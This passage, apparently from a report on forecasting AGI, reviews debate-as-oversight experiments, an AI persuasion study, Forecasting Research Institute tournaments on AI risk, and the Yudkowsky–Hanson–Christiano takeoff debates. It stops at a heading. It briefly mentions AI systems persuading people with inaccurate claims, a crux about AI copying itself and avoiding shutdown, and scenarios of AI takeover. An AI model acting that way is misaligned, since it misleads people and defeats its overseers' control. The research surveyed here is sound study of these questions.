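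The earliest successful experiment used science-fiction stories. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people at New York University, most of them from its debating team, and had them take turns as debaters and judges. The debaters had read a story and could quote short passages, which were marked as genuine. The judge, who had not read the story, chose between two answers to a question about it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar stories but had language models debate.

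In two later experiments, language models argued about real-world topics, on which judges can already have opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, selected 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

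| Experiment | Subject | Correct after one advocate | Correct after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Stories the judges had not read | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Stories the judges had not read | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | 60% (61% before) | 70% (63% before) |
| Carro and colleagues | Little-known technologies | 49% (51% before) | 58% (41% before) |

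In all four experiments, human judges did better after a debate than after hearing one advocate. But this comparison favors debate because an advocate who is wrong half the time is a weak baseline, as *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) acknowledges. In that paper, language models both debated and judged, and debate showed no clear advantage over letting the judge answer unaided. A lone advocate resembles a single podcast guest in that the listener cannot tell whether the guest will turn out to be right. But podcast guests choose their own positions, so they are probably right more often than an advocate assigned an answer at random.

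Accuracy also fell as the experiments became more like a timeline debate. In the story experiments, a debater who was right could often quote a passage that settled the question. People debating AGI timelines have little evidence that decisive, because most of their evidence is already public and none of it gives the date AGI will arrive.

The experiment by Carro and colleagues is a closer match, but its 16-point rise in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Of the 92 judges, 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after it. Because they began below 50 per cent, a debate that merely confused them into guessing would have raised their accuracy by about nine points. If all 92 had tossed coins, at least 53 would have been right about one time in eleven. Judges in another part of the experiment, who read the same kind of debate, reached 63 per cent, so the benefit is probably real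 but small.

The results for people with strong opinions are more encouraging. COVID sceptics improved by seven percentage points after a debate, as much as the judges with mainstream views, although Mercier had expected people with strong opinions to think of counterarguments, hear no reply and become more certain. Debate's advantage over a lone advocate was smaller for sceptics and not statistically significant, but only because the lone advocate had helped them too. Among the mainstream judges, 23 per cent of all judgments changed from right to wrong after a lone advocate spoke, compared with 9 per cent after a debate. However, the judges could question the speakers, which most of the audience at a public debate cannot do.

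Judges were much better at choosing the right answer than at knowing how sure to be. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. This is a proper scoring rule, under which judges do best on average by stating what they really believe. A judge who said 50 per cent and stopped at once would score −1, while confident mistakes are penalised heavily, with a judge who gave the correct answer only 5 per cent scoring −4.3. Judges of human debates picked the right answer 84 per cent of the time but averaged −0.89, barely better than saying 50 per cent at the start. When they were at least 95 per cent sure, they were right 88 per cent of the time. Judges who heard a lone human advocate averaged −1.24, which is worse than saying 50 per cent at the start.

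Overconfidence matters for timelines because the useful output of a debate is a probability for each date. The New York judges remained overconfident even though they learned the correct answer after every session. A listener who leaves a debate 95 per cent sure that AGI will arrive by 2035 will get no such feedback for years.

Michael and colleagues also examined the human debates in which the judge chose wrongly. In 46 per cent of them, the debater with the correct answer had failed to use an important piece of evidence. In 38 per cent the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 25 per cent the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply. A debate could have more than one of these faults. Much of the error therefore came from haste and poor preparation, which organisers can reduce. It also means that the better forecaster may lose a debate only because she left out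 her best evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, it argued so poorly that debate lost its advantage. Judges were right 78 per cent of the time after these debates, compared with 80 per cent after hearing a single AI advocate.

More rounds of debate do not always help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), language models judged answers to programming and logic problems after a second model had criticised them. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and one independent critique supplied most of the benefit. Debate helped in three of the five pairs of models. In those, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to record the disagreement as testimony without checking it. Elasky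 and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and human audiences may behave differently. Still, someone who hears a well-known forecaster call a measurement unreliable, and cannot check the claim, is in much the same position as the judges who did not benefit from debate.

If several people judge a debate, it seems better to count their votes than to make them agree. When Carro and colleagues combined their human judges' answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43 per cent before the debate to 63 per cent after it, and to 65 per cent when more confident judges' votes counted for more. Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy. The accuracy of panels of identical language models fell from 49 to 44 per cent when they had to reach a consensus, and judges in the minority often switched to the majority's answer even when their own was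 right.

Carro's judges gained nothing from discussion, which seems to contradict the Eiffel Tower experiment. The results may differ because the people in the auditorium each had different bits of knowledge, while Carro's judges had all just read the same transcript and had little to tell each other. A panel judging a debate about AGI would be more like Carro's judges, unless the organisers chose members with different expertise.

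All these judges chose between two answers, one of which was correct. Two predicted dates for AGI may both be wrong, so a panel could more reasonably rule on the smaller claims that can be checked immediately.

It is less clear whether settling small claims improves people's view of the large one. Carro and colleagues had judges read a debate on one claim and then answer a question about a related one. For example, a judge who had read about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Judges answered 58 per cent of the related questions correctly, against 51 per cent before the debate. The researchers took this to suggest that the benefit carries over, but the result was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

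### Whether the more persuasive speaker is right

Khan and colleagues found that making language models more persuasive made judges more accurate when two equally skilled models debated, but less accurate when a single model argued alone. In the debates, accuracy rose because the extra skill helped the side with the correct answer more than the side with the wrong one. The researchers made the models more persuasive mainly by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. The judges in these tests were also language models, and the debaters could again prove that their quotations were genuine.

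The largest study of persuasion by experts tested speakers who had no opponent. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, three of them on political attitudes, with 6,923 people in total. In those three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen their topics and done about eight hours of paid research. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

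The source of the advantage matters more here than who won. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12, and the AI became no more persuasive than debaters who had received coaching. Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims.

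Listeners were almost no help in catching errors. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had nearly no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. These findings are the best evidence for the objection that false claims are easier to make than to refute, because they suggest that an audience will not reward a speaker for being accurate.

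Some of the study's figures suggest that the number of claims is not the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make 54 per cent more claims, but their persuasiveness did not rise significantly. After coaching they still made only about five claims per conversation, yet they matched the restricted AI, which made 12, in persuasiveness. The restriction changed the length and speed of the replies as well as the number of claims, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects.

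The results also do not show that false conclusions beat true ones. Whether Britain should adopt a policy has no correct answer, so the researchers could check only the claims made in support of the policy. Nobody was there to contradict the speaker. An opponent in a debate about AGI could do that, but could not address every claim if the speaker made a dozen in ten minutes. Equal speaking time does not solve this problem, but limiting the number of claims might. The study covered only written conversations between strangers, so the effect could be larger or smaller on a stage.

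Most of the persuasion also wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants in the policy experiments for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A vote at the end of a public debate could similarly record a change of mind that disappears within a year. Asking the audience again after several months would show whether the change had lasted. Some early indicators might also have resolved by then, showing whether the change was in the right direction.

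## Forecasting tournaments that made opponents argue

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the expert panel mentioned earlier, has twice asked people who disagreed about AI to argue with each other for weeks or months while it recorded their probabilities. Unlike the judges in the laboratory experiments, these participants argued about questions that nobody could yet answer. Both projects dealt mainly with whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and only partly with when AGI will arrive. Neither brought the two sides much closer.

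### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, who had made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, and 80 were experts. Rose Hadshar's summary, written with the Institute, swaps these numbers, but the Institute's breakdown of the experts by field adds up to 80. Only 32 of the experts specialised in AI. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts were therefore probably more worried about AI than researchers in general.

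Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group. The merged groups argued again, and each member submitted new forecasts. Every team also wrote a summary of its main arguments.

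The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. In the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, they asked for explanations that would change others' views "in the right direction". Under this rule nobody gains by persuading people of something false, whereas a speaker in a stage debate gains from any change in the audience's vote. The rule works only if somebody eventually learns the outcome, and no participant could expect to be scored soon on a forecast for 2100.

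Two of the questions concerned the arrival of AGI. One was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligent machines, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. The other was when a single AI system would first meet four criteria. It had to pass a two-hour Turing test against a questioner trying to expose it, answer questions from many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. Hadshar reports these median answers:

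| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | Experts in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| AI meets the four criteria | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% range for that date | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |

The two groups' ranges for the four criteria overlap by more than sixty years. Also, only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom, and only nine answered the one about the four criteria.

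The answers also depended heavily on wording. In the months after the tournament, the Institute asked participants how likely AGI was by 2070, defining it as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. The median was 13 per cent among superforecasters and 25 per cent among experts. Both figures are lower than the same groups gave for Bostrom's affirmation by 2050, although the new question allowed twenty more years. The definition may not explain the whole difference, because the later survey had more respondents, no discussion and no reward for accuracy.

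In its summary, one team attributed its disagreement to members' choice of evidence. Those with short timelines extrapolated from the language models of the previous year or two, while those with long timelines pointed to about 75 years of failed optimistic predictions. Other teams debated whether more computing power would be enough for AGI or a new breakthrough was needed. One summary included a warning that most of the team "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". Some of the arguments were other people's forecasts, and deferring to those is how an information cascade begins. One team wrote that it might be wise to defer to Ajeya Cotra, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the Metaculus community.

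### Why the two camps stayed apart

Avital Morris recalled in a later post written with the Institute that the organisers had expected argument to bring the forecasts together. After producing more than five million words of reasoning, participants disagreed nearly as much as they had at the start on the questions that divided them most. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent.

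One explanation is that participants never properly engaged with each other. Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that many of them had hardly encountered the arguments about extinction before, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also considering a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster but thought AI was underrated, wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that he had spent so long among people who shared his view that he was unprepared to explain it to anyone who thought recent advances were mostly hype.

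Tiredness may have contributed. Participants had been working for months by the time the two camps met, and the rules no longer required them to post in the forum. Some said afterwards that they had lost motivation, and one doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated subjects. Fifty-one per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to their views.

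Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation. Participants may have looked for support for what they already believed, especially when they faced little risk of being proved wrong soon, whereas the ideal reasoners in Aumann's proof would have moved towards each other. As evidence, the paper reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

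The first finding need not reflect badly on the participants, since someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after it surpasses people has no reason to make unusual forecasts about the next three years. The second is hard to explain if the participants listened carefully. Neither finding explains why the superforecasters did not change their minds. They may have started from different priors, in which case even sharing all the evidence might not have produced agreement.

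### How the short-range AI forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI. Three of the four results concern benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The fourth is AI systems' gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had expected in 2035 and experts in 2030.

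| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts | Ratio in the experts' favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The ratio in the last column is a Bayes factor, the probability one side gave to what happened divided by the probability the other side gave it. The four results are not independent, because they all depended on how quickly language models improved. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If they count as a single result, the average probabilities of 24.6 and 9.7 per cent favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. The true strength of the evidence lies between these two figures, probably nearer the lower one.

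Sarma and colleagues describe similar results from an earlier set of benchmark forecasts, which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. AI researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and the superforecasters' forecasts were the furthest off. In the second year, the researchers' calibration improved, while the superforecasters kept underestimating progress. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus community were the best calibrated.

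Across all 38 questions in the tournament, though, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress and the experts expected more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. The experts had also predicted faster change in AI than the superforecasters did, and there it made them more accurate. Their better AI scores may come from knowledge of the field, or from an optimism about technology that happened to be correct for AI.

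Two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the existing trend, also did at least as well as individual forecasters. This was partly because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but that is an effect of averaging and doesn't require participants to argue with each other.

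The scores don't show whether the sceptics or the worriers are right about long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of that risk. This is a rough test for AI, because the accuracy scores also cover subjects such as bioweapons and carbon capture.

The choice of questions limited what scoring could achieve. Morris notes that experts and superforecasters often agreed about the short-range events meant to be early indicators of the long-range risks, which made those events useless for that purpose.

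The question of whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists should separate the camps better. If he does, the result will favour the AI experts over the superforecasters by 9 to 1. If he does not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is very weak evidence.

### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The Institute designed its next project partly to test whether more time and better opponents would change minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 between 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI.

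The sceptics were tournament participants who had each put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent, and who had impressed the researchers or other participants with their reasoning and willingness to cooperate. Nine were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI, whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. The organisers found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's charitable funder, and then through a wider search. Nearly all the sceptics were professional generalists and all the concerned participants were specialists, so readers cannot separate differences of opinion from differences of background in the project's results.

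Before the discussions began, the sceptics read a series of essays in which Holden Karnofsky argues that this could be the most important century in history. Most of them also attended three sessions with specialists on AI risk. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes, and a moderator usually steered the call. The rest of the debate took place in an online forum, where moderators intervened when exchanges became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

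Despite all this effort, the forecasts changed little. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The participants' reasons suggest that the debate did little to bring the groups closer. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three credited the response of governments and the public to AI after the release of GPT-4, which they had seen in the news. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, one had moved some probability to a less severe outcome, and one gave no reason.

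Rosenberg and colleagues found that each camp could summarise the other's arguments well, which they regard as moderate evidence against the idea that the camps had failed to engage with or understand each other. A reader replying to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* pointed out that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out the claim that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The concerned group had put that claim first in its own account.

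### How to score a crux

Participants and researchers proposed about 250 cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030. Every two weeks the researchers turned about 11 of the most promising into forecasting questions, and participants spent roughly ten minutes on each. The researchers developed the best of the resulting 33 questions into four more careful ones, which took about an hour each.

For every question, a participant gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of a catastrophe if it did. Together with the participant's current probability of a catastrophe, these answers determine the probability they should give if the event does not happen, and any other figure would contradict them. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 25 per cent, thinks that some event has a 20 per cent chance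 of happening, and would lower their estimate to 6.2 per cent if it did. If the event does not happen, they must raise their estimate to 29.7 per cent, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

The *value of information* of a question measures how much a person expects its answer to change their belief. A question like the one in the example is roughly 5 to 10 per cent as informative as being told for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe. At least half of the participants on each side had a question at least this informative.

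The *value of discrimination* measures how much the answer to a question should narrow or widen the gap between two people's forecasts. In a hypothetical example, a concerned forecaster gives some alarming event a 60 per cent chance. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 35 per cent if the event happens and 10 per cent if it does not, so her current estimate is 25 per cent. A sceptic gives the event a 10 per cent chance. He puts the risk at 11 per cent if it happens and 1 per cent if it does not, so his current estimate is 2 per cent. The gap between them is 23 points, and it would become 24 points if the event happened or 9 if it did not. Even by the concerned forecaster's odds, the expected gap is 0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 9 = 18 points.

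Most of this narrowing comes from their disagreement about the event. If the sceptic also gave it a 60 per cent chance and kept his other two answers, he would now be at 7 per cent. The gap would already be 18 points, and they could expect it to stay there. In general, two people who agree on how likely an event is cannot expect its outcome to bring them closer. A moderator looking for useful early indicators should therefore ask both sides how likely the event is and what they would conclude from it.

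The project's best crux for narrowing disagreement was whether METR, or a similar group, would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer should reduce the gap between the median pair of opponents by about 5 per cent, from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments about such abilities but would take a demonstration seriously. Concerned participants would worry less if years of progress passed without one.

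That is little to find in two months of searching, but nobody knows what a good score would be, because no earlier project had measured AI questions this way. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that probably no single question could settle a large dispute, since people who knew of one would already disagree less.

The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about whether researchers can make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, which people often argue about, were not strong cruxes. They might be stronger in a debate about timelines, where the speed of progress is the main issue. Both sides expected to learn a lot from whether people in their own camp changed their minds by 2030, perhaps because they trusted those people to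 notice important evidence.

### What the collaboration found about dates

The collaboration's central question was about risk, but it also uncovered a large disagreement about timing. Both camps expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned group. Asking only about this event would have suggested that the camps agreed. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked in what year AI would have displaced humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

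The two camps' forecasts were closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes less severe than extinction, such as very low human well-being. The concerned group then gave a 40 per cent chance of at least one such outcome, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent. The concerned group placed most of its probability before 2100, whereas the sceptics spread theirs across the centuries. Much of the apparent disagreement over whether AI would do severe harm was therefore about timing.

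The two sides based their dates on different precedents. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from what happened to other species, including large mammals on most continents, when humans arrived. The concerned participants also trusted long theoretical arguments more. A reader of the Institute's summary suggested that this was because someone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it will happen, while someone who expects continuity can point to the record.

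### The expert panel since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), collects forecasts over three years and does not set opponents against each other. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys about AI's future abilities, adoption and effects. The panel has more than 330 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry, as well as 60 superforecasters, and members of the public also answer the surveys. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* presents a wave of questions about the hiring and market value of technology companies and the use of AI in AI research, which some experts believe will lead to an explosion of AI abilities. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on another wave, which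 asked about AGI and METR's measure of the length of task that AI can complete, and repeated a question from the panel's first survey in summer 2025.

Repeated surveys can show whether the same people change their forecasts as AI develops, but the results still depend on how the questions are worded. In one early question, the Institute asked panel members to predict other people's judgement of an event instead of the event itself, and then misreported what the answers meant. It revised its report after readers objected, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes the mistake. Debaters who let an expert panel decide whether AGI has arrived would run a similar risk, because they would be forecasting the panel's opinion as well as the technology.

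Forecasts of AI progress made since the tournament have mostly erred in the same direction, by expecting too little. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored the forecasts of several groups against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public expected much too little progress, and AI experts did better but still expected too little. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the result suits his position, but he also scored his own forecasts as too slow.

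Panel members can read at least some of each other's reasoning once the Forecasting Research Institute publishes it. For example, its *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains how one member approached questions about mathematics and self-driving cars. Reading a published explanation is a much weaker exchange than having to answer an opponent. If the panel's median moves between two waves, readers cannot tell from the surveys alone whether another member's argument or a new AI model moved it.

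## Written debates on the speed of AI progress, 2008 to 2021

Two long written debates about AI are old enough to compare with later events. Both concern takeoff, the pace of progress once AI does much of the research on AI. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in both that progress would be sudden, against the economist Robin Hanson in 2008 and the AI researcher Paul Christiano in 2021. Views on takeoff affect predictions of when AGI will arrive, though neither debate was mainly about that date. Someone who expects a sudden jump cannot conclude from the weakness of today's systems that AGI is far off.

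### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky exchanged a long series of blog posts about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, a process they called "foom". According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they debated it again in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects the posts and a transcript of the live debate in 730 pages.

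According to the mathematician Haggstrom (2013), Hanson thought that researchers would learn to run human brains as software, and that people could then copy minds cheaply, which would quickly transform the labour market and the economy. Haggstrom wrote that Yudkowsky gave more weight to an AI that builds a smarter AI, which builds a smarter one still, until within weeks or even hours one of them can take over the world. Scott Alexander, who read the debate as it happened, describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* as a dispute about pace. Hanson compared AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which inventions built on one another for decades or centuries. Yudkowsky thought the change would take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one started counting.

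Events have tested only the order in which the technologies would arrive. Machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation, which counts against Hanson. It is unclear how much, because neither summary reports a probability either man gave to that order. The claims about pace apply only once AI can do the research that produces better AI, so nothing that happened in the 2010s could refute them. Even a completed takeoff might not settle the argument. If it ended in 2027, Hanson could date its start to the language model GPT-3 in 2020 and count seven years, while Yudkowsky could date it to the first AI that needed no human researchers and count months.

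Yudkowsky nevertheless claimed in 2021 that reality had been trending "to the Eliezer side of Eliezer, on the Eliezer-Hanson axis", meaning that events had departed further from Hanson's view than Yudkowsky's own forecasts had. The claim is fair about which technology came first and how soon, but it is not evidence of a sudden takeoff, since no AI had improved itself within hours or weeks. Yudkowsky has also said that deep learning scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than in the picture he had presented to Hanson, so his own forecast was wrong too.

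The debate was also of little help to readers who rejected what both men assumed. A contributor to Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would emerge gradually and in many places at once if it emerged at all. But he was surprised that Hanson considered one plausible.

### Christiano's test for gradual progress

Christiano made the gradual view more precise in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, growing at just under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. Christiano therefore expected several years of growth at almost seven times the current rate before anything more extreme, though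 according to Alexander he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already be very valuable. Where there is a lot of money to be made, many people look for improvements and adopt each one as they find it, so no single discovery should produce a huge leap. Computers, ships and chess programs all improved in this way.

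Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in September 2021. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he argued that a small difference in design can make an enormous difference in effect, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out, shrinking about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations. If each leads to 1.001, the reaction grows by about the same factor over that time. He also pointed out that chimpanzees have most of the mental equipment of humans but far less than a tenth of their impact on the world.

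Christiano replied to the second example that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could bring a large gain that nothing had yet exploited. AI companies, he argued, do select for usefulness and would already have taken any such gain. The exchange persuaded Alexander not to give the chimpanzee analogy much weight, a modest example of a debate improving a reader's judgment of an argument.

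A harder problem was that progress can be gradual by one measure and sudden by another. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. Readers of the debate had the same difficulty with GPT-3. One pointed out that the GPT models had continued a trend in how well language models predict text. Another replied that people had not been able to tell from the trend at what point the models would become useful. Both can be right, so they could have agreed about the data and still disagreed about whether progress had been gradual.

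Christiano and Yudkowsky came closer to a testable disagreement on self-improvement. Christiano expected AI that was mediocre at improving AI to come well before AI that was great at it. Yudkowsky answered that the gap might be a month, or possibly an hour. Lifland and colleagues estimated a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, rising to 1.7 times by November. If this counts as mediocre self-improvement, that stage has lasted at least six months without runaway progress, which fits Christiano's view better. Yudkowsky could object that an AI helping human researchers is not yet improving itself, and the debate produced no definition that would settle the point.

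### The search for a question that would separate them

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky tried repeatedly to find an event in the near future that they disagreed about. In the published transcript, they first discuss EfficientZero, an AI system that had recently learned to play Atari games from about two hours of play. Yudkowsky thought that a jump this large might refute Christiano's view.

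Christiano disagreed. He found another commentator's estimate plausible that the new system needed about a quarter as much play as its predecessor, and he guessed that the two previous years had brought improvements of about fourfold and twofold. Few people had been working on the problem, whereas his theory concerned crowded and valuable fields. He said the theory would be seriously challenged if a major AI application came from a clever insight in a field that few people were working on. Yudkowsky replied that smooth progress in unprofitable fields should then not count in Christiano's favour either. The objection was fair, and Christiano answered only that most things people work hard on improve gradually, and that he would rather make predictions in advance.

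Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, including benchmark scores, industrial robots, machine translation, and which company would reach a given result first. He gave a one in three chance that Tesla would have fully self-driving cars in 2024. If it did not, he gave a 10 per cent chance that its rival Waymo would be operating in about half of the big American cities. For translation, his median forecast was a system about as good as a skilled bilingual typist. Yudkowsky had suggested these topics but gave no probabilities for them, so the outcomes cannot show who was the better forecaster.

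Yudkowsky complained in turn that whenever he named an event, Christiano told him the present was too unlike the conditions his theory described. Each man was also discussing evidence he thought irrelevant. Yudkowsky said elsewhere in the conversations that he was discussing historical changes in ship size only to understand why Christiano and an ally, Carl Shulman, thought they mattered.

The two theories were hard to test against each other, mainly because they predicted much the same thing until shortly before the end. Christiano expected steady growth to speed up over years, while Yudkowsky expected it to continue until an AI crossed a threshold and killed everyone. Yudkowsky did not think useful AI would show up in economic statistics before then, because he expected regulators to keep much of it off the market. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky seriously suggested that AI might destroy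 the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car.

In such a case, observers can learn very little from the next few years about who is right. Suppose a gradualist gives some trend a 90 per cent chance of continuing for three years, and her opponent, who finds the future harder to predict, gives it 85 per cent. If the trend continues, the result favours her by 1.06 to 1 (90 to 85), and if it breaks, the result favours him by 1.5 to 1 (15 to 10). The probable outcome is almost no evidence for either side, and even the improbable one is weak evidence. Debaters with different timelines can face the same difficulty. A forecaster who expects an intelligence explosion in 2029 and one who expects current methods to stall in 2030 may agree about every benchmark result due in 2027.

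Yudkowsky listed some events he thought more likely under Christiano's theory than under his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years, or a company spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. But Christiano did not expect anyone to spend that much until after the danger from AI had been dealt with. He offered a bet on growth instead, giving a 25 per cent chance that automation would produce four consecutive years of growth above 10 per cent before 2045. Four years at 10 per cent compound to 46 per cent, less than half the growth in his original test. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano admits that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was visibly about to end.

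Readers still changed their minds, although no prediction had come true or failed in the meantime. In a survey by one reader, Rafael Harth, the median answer moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strong agreement with Christiano) to 9 (strong agreement with Yudkowsky). Alexander also reports that the Metaculus forecast for Christiano's doubling test fell by about 4 per cent after the debate, to 69 per cent. One survey participant was not surprised by the shift toward Yudkowsky, because in the part they had read he made many arguments and Christiano made almost none.

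### The olympiad bet

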